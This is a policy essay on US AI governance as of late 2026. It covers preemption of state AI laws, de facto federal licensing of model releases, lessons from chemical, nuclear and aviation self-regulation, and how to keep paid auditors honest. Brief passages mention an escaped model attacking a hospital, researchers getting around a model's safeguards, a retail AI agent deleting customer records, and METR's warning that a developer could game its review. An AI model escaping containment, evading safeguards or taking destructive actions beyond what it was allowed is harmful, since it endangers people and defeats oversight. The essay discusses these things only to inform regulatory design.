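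The cost of divergent state rules is an important part of the case for a single national rule, but the evidence for it is poor. The chief economist of the trade group CCIA estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is a forecast that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Nobody in the debate seems to have measured how much extra companies spend because states' AI rules differ.

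The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of bills is a poor measure of cost, since many laws may not affect the same company or may require the same thing. On the other side, EPIC's director, Butler (2025), wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. That may well be true, but a company that is able to comply can still waste money doing so. A better test would compare what similar companies spent on compliance before and after another state passed its own version of a law.

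### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides or forbids the rules of a lower one. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and the White House has since tried other methods.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Butler objected that a president cannot eliminate state laws. The order can therefore work only through lawsuits and money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict.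 EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

Political pressure has had more visible results. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate, although a House committee had approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

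The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from regulating AI development. It also said states should not penalise developers when someone else uses their products unlawfully. But *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the same plan would let local authorities decide where data centres go and let states choose how they buy AI for their own use. A city that relies on purchasing terms or zoning would therefore lose much less authority than a state that regulates training.

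Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made a similar distinction in their draft bill of June 2026. It would have suspended, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, while leaving rules on use to the states. The suspended laws would have included California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the suspension. Fiefia said in December that three years is a very long time in AI.

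Obernolte and Trahan then moved the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the bill would bar states, cities and counties from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas of frontier AI: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. They could still regulate use, protect minors and choose what to buy. The advocacy group ARI objected that these restrictions would start immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish.

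State attorneys general would still help enforce the rules. They could request the companies' incident reports and audits, and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) about the June draft says this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". This division of labour is sensible because a national standard doesn't require a single national enforcer, and a state attorney general could still act if the federal one lost interest.

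On 19 November Trahan proposed a bigger concession, floor preemption, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. If the federal law required incident reports within five days, a state could pass a new law requiring them within two, which the July version would not allow. Other cases would be harder to judge. A state law might require reports within two days but cover fewer kinds of incident, and a court would have to decide whether it was more protective. A floor would also preserve much of the variation between states that companies want to eliminate.

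Trahan had not released the full text of the new version by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January 2027, which makes broad preemption less likely. But none of the three panellists at the December debate expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

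### Does early government access amount to licensing?

The federal government has meanwhile become involved in model releases by another route. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order calls this voluntary and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

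Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days, when Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to coordinate with the government on future models.

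On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since a company that declines a "voluntary" request now knows what may happen to it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in June.

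The legal site Just Security points out that the order creates no licence and that the administration could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress. It argues that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is probably right about the law, but courts cannot act until somebody sues, and OpenAI chose to cooperate. Supporters of the administration can also say that the Fable order was an emergency measure. The Atlantic Council cites an unnamed White House official who told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only when that failed. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

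The government has no general legal power to approve models, but for a few weeks in 2026 it decided in practice when two leading companies could offer theirs to the public. It is unclear whether this has become routine. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

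De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers government review before release reasonable in principle, but wants public thresholds and deadlines. There is a precedent for public thresholds in the export rules for encryption software. For decades, the government published the key length that triggered a review while keeping its assessment methods secret. A major argument for national rules is that companies would know what to do. Secret thresholds undermine that argument, since an engineer can at least read 50 different state laws.

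The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a formal power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could challenge either at a hearing and in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

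### Which practices can vary by place

The proposals in Congress separate how companies build AI from how people use it. This is roughly the right division for safety engineering, because a weak rule on building a model can endanger people in other states. If Nevada let developers train models without containing them, an escaped model could attack a hospital in Ohio, however strict Ohio's own law was. Workers in Ohio would be no worse off, though, if Nevada let employers dismiss people on an algorithm's advice alone.

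| Practice | Can the rule differ by place? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Containing a model during training | No | An escaped model can attack computers anywhere |
| Protecting a model from theft | No | A thief can run the copy anywhere |
| Testing dangerous abilities before release | Barely | Every customer gets the same model, though one state can demand extra tests |
| Reporting incidents | Partly | Several governments can receive one report if their definitions match |
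| Blocking a kind of output | Partly | The company must know where the user is |
| Operating on streets | Yes | Roads, weather and traffic differ |
| Use in schools | Yes | Pupils' ages, staffing and parents' wishes differ |
| Use in hiring and firing | Yes | Employment law already differs between states |

The rules in the last three rows can be strict. Mondaq reports that California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer can comply in California and use a different process in Nevada without changing the model.

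It is hard to block an AI output in only one state. Since August 2026, Minnesota has banned technology that turns a picture of a real person into a realistic nude image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the developer xAI sued on free-speech grounds. A federal court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. A developer could try to block such images only for users in Minnesota, but people can disguise their location. Anthropic had a similar problem with a restriction on foreign users, when it could not tell which users were foreign and had to shut off access for everyone.

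A state can set a rule that has to be the same across the country. Most leading American developers are based in California, so a California law on containment would also protect people in Ohio. Nevada could not undo that protection by passing a weaker law, unless developers moved there. Without a federal law, California can in effect write the national rule, which appeals to people who want stronger safeguards soon but is unfair to everyone who cannot vote there.

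The line between building and using a model is also less clear in practice. The retailer whose AI agent deletes customer records decides what the agent may delete, but the developer's training affects whether the agent asks first. If the retailer trains the model further on its own records, it may be a developer as well as a user. ARI worries that the FRONTIER Act's restrictions, although aimed at catastrophic risk, could also reach state laws that protect patients and consumers. If a state required a medical chatbot to pass safety tests before hospitals used it, and only the developer could run those tests, the developer might argue in court that the state was regulating development rather than use.

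## Do industry-run safety programmes discipline their members?

AI companies already have a joint safety programme in the White House Accord, which relies on rivals to keep each other careful because they share a reputation. The chemical, nuclear and airline industries set up joint safety programmes long ago, after disasters had frightened the public, and the records of those programmes differ a lot.

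### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that few people distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

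*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" without giving an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish each other.

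American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare the emissions of members and non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and products, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

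Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than other firms. The yearly rate at which firms cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and customers to the firms outside it.

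Responsible Care may not have caused its members' slower improvement. When King and Lenox used a method that allows for fixed differences between firms, the gap on their main measure was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the study, and few did, since membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that the programme slowed it.

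### How selection misleads

Companies choose whether to join a programme, which makes members hard to compare with non-members. Suppose there are 100 companies. Half are careful and have one accident a year each, and half are careless and have three. If 40 careful companies and 10 careless ones join a programme that has no effect on safety, members will average 1.4 accidents and non-members 2.6, so the programme will look effective. If 40 careless companies and 10 careful ones join instead, the averages will swap and the programme will look harmful.

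Careless companies have a reason to join industry-run programmes, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as one of the main obstacles to such programmes, along with members who sign up and then do little.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove the effect of selection by looking for circumstances that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, suppose local politicians force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. But the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The researchers can use such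 pressures to predict which plants will belong to members, then test whether predicted membership is associated with more or less pollution. The method would fail if Dow's engineers took cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana, so they also ran statistical checks for this.

In a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, covering 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

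The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It mostly found no average difference, although a few calculations showed an increase of 7% to 9%. Neither version found that members cut pollution more than non-members did.

Responsible Care does seem to have reduced accidents. In a separate paper, the same two economists found that it lowered their likelihood at members' plants by about 69%. This may be because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while routine emissions rarely do. King and Lenox point out that the programme set out to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think as well as by solving the problem. If AI companies behave similarly, they will police each other's highly visible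 failures better than harms that few people notice.

Responsible Care has since added outside checks. In 2002 the industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every participant has needed independent certification since 2005. An article from Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says a federal report partly credited King and Lenox's research with improving the programme. Their results and those of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore apply to programmes without outside checks, as Responsible Care was at first.

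### The nuclear operators' institute

The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down earlier that year. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously. It now has 22 members, according to its own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

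INPO inspects its members. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered in 2011 whether oil companies should copy INPO, reported that a team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and avoided checklists because INPO did not want plants to aim only to satisfy a list.

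INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO does not publish the grades, arguing that plant staff would be less frank with inspectors if outsiders could use the reports against them.

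Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants, also charges less for sites with top grades. A company that left INPO would have to prove to the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the commission expected the insurer's board to consider dropping the company. INPO can also complain to a member's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. Suspension from INPO is therefore a much bigger threat than expulsion from Responsible Care was, because a chemical company could carry on without the association.

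The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a plant regardless of INPO's opinion of it. If INPO learns that a company has not reported a plant's violation of federal rules, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. The NRC also does its own inspections. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for these inspections.

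The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC can reinforce each other. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. INPO pressed the company for years, but the plant closed only when INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut it down. When the company submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO called it seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

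### What the nuclear record can show

The US nuclear industry's safety and operating figures improved greatly after 1980. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that the median number of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.3 in 1980 to zero in 2000. Over the same period, the median share of potential output that plants could produce rose from 62.7% to 91.1%. By 2018, industrial accident rates and workers' total radiation dose had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

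Because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no similar American plants outside it to compare with its members' plants. The NRC was also developing its rules during these decades, and operators were gaining experience. Companies had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns too, since a stopped reactor earns nothing. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, credits the companies, the NRC and INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO says the companies' own teams deserve "the bulk of the credit".

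INPO's accounts of individual successes have a similar problem. Main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began sending review teams in 2004, stopped when performance improved, and returned to the subject in 2016 after new problems appeared. The visits may well have helped, but some improvement is likely after an unusually bad period even without intervention, because any bad luck that contributed to it is unlikely to continue.

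The most dangerous faults can also be missing from the data. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The corrosion had spread for several years, so INPO's inspectors had presumably visited during that time. The regulator, the NRC, missed it too. According to Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), the NRC announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers, on the same day that it reported how far the corrosion had reduced safety margins.

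In a confidential report, INPO blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned other members that they might have the same problem. The public learned this only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). Secrecy may make inspections franker, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good they are.

### How airlines agree on fixes

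The Commercial Aviation Safety Team was founded in the late 1990s after several bad crashes. Its members include airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The team tries to get its members to agree on what to fix first, and does not grade or punish them.

Its analysts study groups of similar accidents, such as crashes in which a pilot flew a working aircraft into a hillside. They list everything that contributed to each crash and propose ways to prevent it, such as equipment, training or new procedures. They estimate how many of the past accidents each measure would have prevented, and another group examines its cost and practicality. The team then adopts the most promising measures by consensus, members carry them out voluntarily, and analysts use data from ordinary flights to check whether the danger is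 decreasing.

People agree more readily to a fix they must carry out if they helped to choose it. Pilots can object that a new alarm will distract them, and manufacturers can say how long they need to install it. The FAA can also make a fix mandatory. In 2000 it required airlines to fit a system that warns pilots when they are approaching high ground, and gave them until 2005 to equip their existing aircraft. For that measure at least, voluntary agreement was only part of the reason airlines adopted it.

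The team's goal was to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% in ten years. The FAA says the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and it credits the team as well as new aircraft, regulations and other work.

Safety had been improving long before the team existed. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the United States had 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year in the 1950s and only four or five by 1991, although airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights. The accident rate per flight had therefore fallen by at least 97%, or roughly 10% a year. Ten more years at that pace would have left about 35% of the original risk. The FAA's figure leaves 17%, about half as much. On this rough estimate, the team and everything else that changed in those years together halved the risk that the earlier trend would have left. The estimate may understate the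 team's contribution, because the early figures include gains from the switch to jet engines that airlines could not repeat.

The fall was almost certainly real. In the 1990s, American passenger airlines had about one crash a year that killed 20 or more people. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, they did not have another until January 2025. If the old rate had continued, the chance of a gap that long would have been less than one in a million. But we cannot tell from these figures how much of the improvement the team caused.

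### How AI companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak its models.

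The researchers looked for answers in material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
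| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only Google and Inflection had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

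These scores reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company may protect its models well but say little about how, because a detailed description could help an attacker and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Some high scores are also uninformative, such as the 92% average for labelling AI-generated sound and images, which was largely due to companies that made no such products receiving the points automatically. Wang and colleagues add that public information cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

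The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes technical guidance for its members. But its founders were among the first companies to sign the commitments, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, selection explains part of the gap here too.

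In a more recent example involving a single company, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up with them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

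This argument has some force, because a careful company that stops alone bears the whole burden and may achieve little if its rivals take its place. It also supports a rule that binds all companies, and Anthropic has since called for compulsory testing by law. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, and that is when Anthropic decided the promise no longer made sense. No outside body could hold the company to its word or even demand a hearing before it changed the policy. OpenAI dropped a model release in September 2026, which shows that a company can also stop without a standing promise, but then outsiders cannot know in advance what would make it do so.

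### What AI companies have and lack

The table compares the older programmes with the arrangements that American AI companies had in early December 2026.

| Feature | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Aviation team | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assess themselves | Mixed teams of INPO staff and peers, about every two years | None by the team; the FAA inspects | Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor |
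| Members see each other's results | No grades for members to compare | Yes, every site's grade | They share safety data | No right to see audit reports |
| Penalty from the programme | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, suspension | None | None stated in the Accord |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Not tied to the programme | Yes, the NRC | Yes, the FAA | EU AI Office, within the EU; no general American power |
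| Number of members | About 180 | 22 | Dozens at most | Six signatories |

Three programmes are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as INPO has nearly all of them. Its record could be due to inspection, insurance, the regulator or a combination of these. But the aviation team has no penalties of its own, so a programme may not need them if a regulator takes part. A lack of expulsions also doesn't prove that a programme is weak, because INPO's members have all stayed too, and they have much more to lose by leaving.

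Responsible Care's members had a shared reputation and many meetings at which executives could embarrass each other. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites an account in which this peer pressure made the programme work. King and Lenox's comparison is better evidence on pollution because it measured plants' emissions, and it found no such benefit. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes usually have outside pressure on their members, impartial checks, and a forum for negotiating new rules. AI companies have the forum, because the Accord commits them to regular meetings, but they have only weak forms of outside pressure and impartial checks.

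AI companies do have the advantage of being few. Six chief executives can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stopped coming. But their fates are only partly shared, because they compete for the same customers. Electricity companies had more in common after Three Mile Island. The public could turn against nuclear power as a whole, and the companies had little reason to fear each other because regulation limited competition between them.

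Competition would also make it harder to copy INPO's inspections. A nuclear engineer on loan from another plant can look at almost anything, because most reactors use well-known designs and operators gain little by hiding them. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see unreleased models and training methods worth billions of dollars. The commission raised the same objection to an INPO for oil companies, whose drilling technology is also secret. It thought they would also want assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

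The pace of inspection would also have to change. A visit every two years suits a reactor that runs for decades, but AI developers may release several models in that time. An AI institute could partly solve this by following INPO, which since 2014 has monitored data from every plant between visits, giving most attention to weak performers and those showing early signs of decline. The institute could receive a steady supply of test results, security alerts and reports of near misses, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

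Permanent inspectors would reduce the risk to trade secrets because they would have no job to return to at a rival company. INPO employs about 305 people, not counting those on loan, and has a yearly budget of about $110 million. Six AI companies could match that budget for about $18 million each a year. Raising the money would be easier than finding a penalty for a company that refuses to let the inspectors in. An INPO member that refused would risk its insurance and attract the regulator's attention, while a signatory of the Accord would risk only bad publicity.

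## Can auditors paid by the companies they audit be made accurate?

Under the White House Accord, six AI companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Economists have tested a remedy on auditors who measured factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing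 false reports.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would usually have cost about 40,000 to do properly. At that price, some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform that they had designed with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They picked about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

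1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

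Towards the end, the colleges also ran surprise backchecks at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups. At these plants, about 44% of readings should have failed. Auditors passed roughly two-thirds of these, so 29% of all readings were false passes. They often reported a figure just below the legal limit, presumably because a much lower figure would have attracted more attention. The table shows this for dust from boiler chimneys, where "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

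| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: false passes as a share of all readings | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust: backcheck readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false passes by about 80%, although the dust readings suggest that some auditors kept inventing figures. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They passed fewer readings under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors signing up.

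Pollution also fell. When the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. Few studies of auditing can show an effect on the harm itself as well as on the reports.

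Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much tougher on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. The size of the fall also depends on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues think they were genuine because the plants had records of breaking the rules.

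An accurate report helps only if someone acts on it. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants, so owners had good reason to fear a truthful audit. By contrast, an auditor hired under the Accord reports to the company that hired it, and that company decides what to do about the findings.

The reform also didn't stop plants from skipping audits. Each year around 30% of them filed no audit, even though the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that skipped audits were especially dirty. If that happens when audits are compulsory, it will probably happen more under a voluntary scheme such as California's.

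### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately, so they cannot say which parts mattered. They doubt that some would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no supervision can keep the money or hand some of it back to the plant. Backchecks give auditors less reason to be honest if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

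The evidence that linking pay to accuracy helps is weaker. Pollution readings in the reformed audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the new pay began. Since every auditor under the new rules got the new pay at the same time, something else could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently faced a backcheck reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

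The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might start colluding with the auditors. They estimate the cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

### What honesty costs an auditor

A calculation shows how the parts of the reform support each other. Suppose a client is worth V to an auditor, and an honest but unfavorable report has a probability s of losing that client. The expected cost of honesty is sV. If a false report has a probability q of being caught, and getting caught costs the auditor P, the expected cost of lying is qP. Honesty has the lower expected cost when qP is greater than sV.

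Suppose, as an invented example, that a client is worth 100,000 rupees to an auditor, honestly reporting bad results has a 50% chance of losing that client, and a false report has a 20% chance of being discovered. Honesty then costs the auditor 50,000 rupees on average, so the penalty for a discovered false report must exceed 250,000 rupees to make lying the worse choice. Assigning auditors at random brings the chance of losing the client close to zero, because the plant can't dismiss the auditor. If that chance fell to 2%, a penalty of just over 10,000 rupees would be enough.

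This leaves out the cost of doing an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been taking no readings would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel, samples and laboratory tests. If c is that extra cost, an honest audit is more profitable only when qP is greater than sV + c. Even with s at zero and q at 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 130,000 rupees. Random assignment therefore still leaves auditors tempted to skip the work, even though it removes the temptation to please the client.

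The chance of discovery, q, matters just as much. If q were 1% instead of 20% in the original example, the penalty would have to exceed 5 million rupees. A small audit firm cannot pay that, and losing its certificate would cost it only its future profits. Harsher punishments can therefore make up for rare checks only up to a point.

SB 813, California's law on approved AI auditors, forbids tying an auditor's fee to the result of the audit. But a company unhappy with the result can still choose another auditor next time, so s stays well above zero. Neither SB 813 nor the Accord provides for backchecks.

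### What carries over to AI

A backcheck requires a measurement that a second auditor can repeat. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college used the same standard procedure at the same outlet and compared the result with the legal limit. Some AI audits can be backchecked in nearly the same way. A second auditor can check whether the retailer's AI agent still has permission to delete records without a backup. A second auditor can also repeat the bias audit that New York City requires for hiring software by recalculating how often the software selects each group of applicants.

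Findings on the big questions about frontier AI are harder to recheck. Two competent teams could spend a month testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon and reach different answers because one thought of a better way to prompt it. If the second team finds a danger that the first missed, the first may have been lazy, dishonest or unlucky. Fining the first team for the discrepancy could punish bad luck, and might also push evaluators to copy each other's methods so that their results match.

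Another difference is that a college could take its own sample from a factory's outlet, while an AI evaluator studying unreleased models sees only what the company lets it see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report both with and without redactions. METR found the process promising, but warned that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

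There are also far fewer AI evaluators than there were auditors in the Gujarat experiment, where 42 firms worked in the first year and the regulator could have disqualified several without stopping the system. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. A government would hesitate to disqualify an evaluator that so many developers use, and it could hardly assign evaluators at random if only two or three could do the job.

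### METR's assessment of Anthropic

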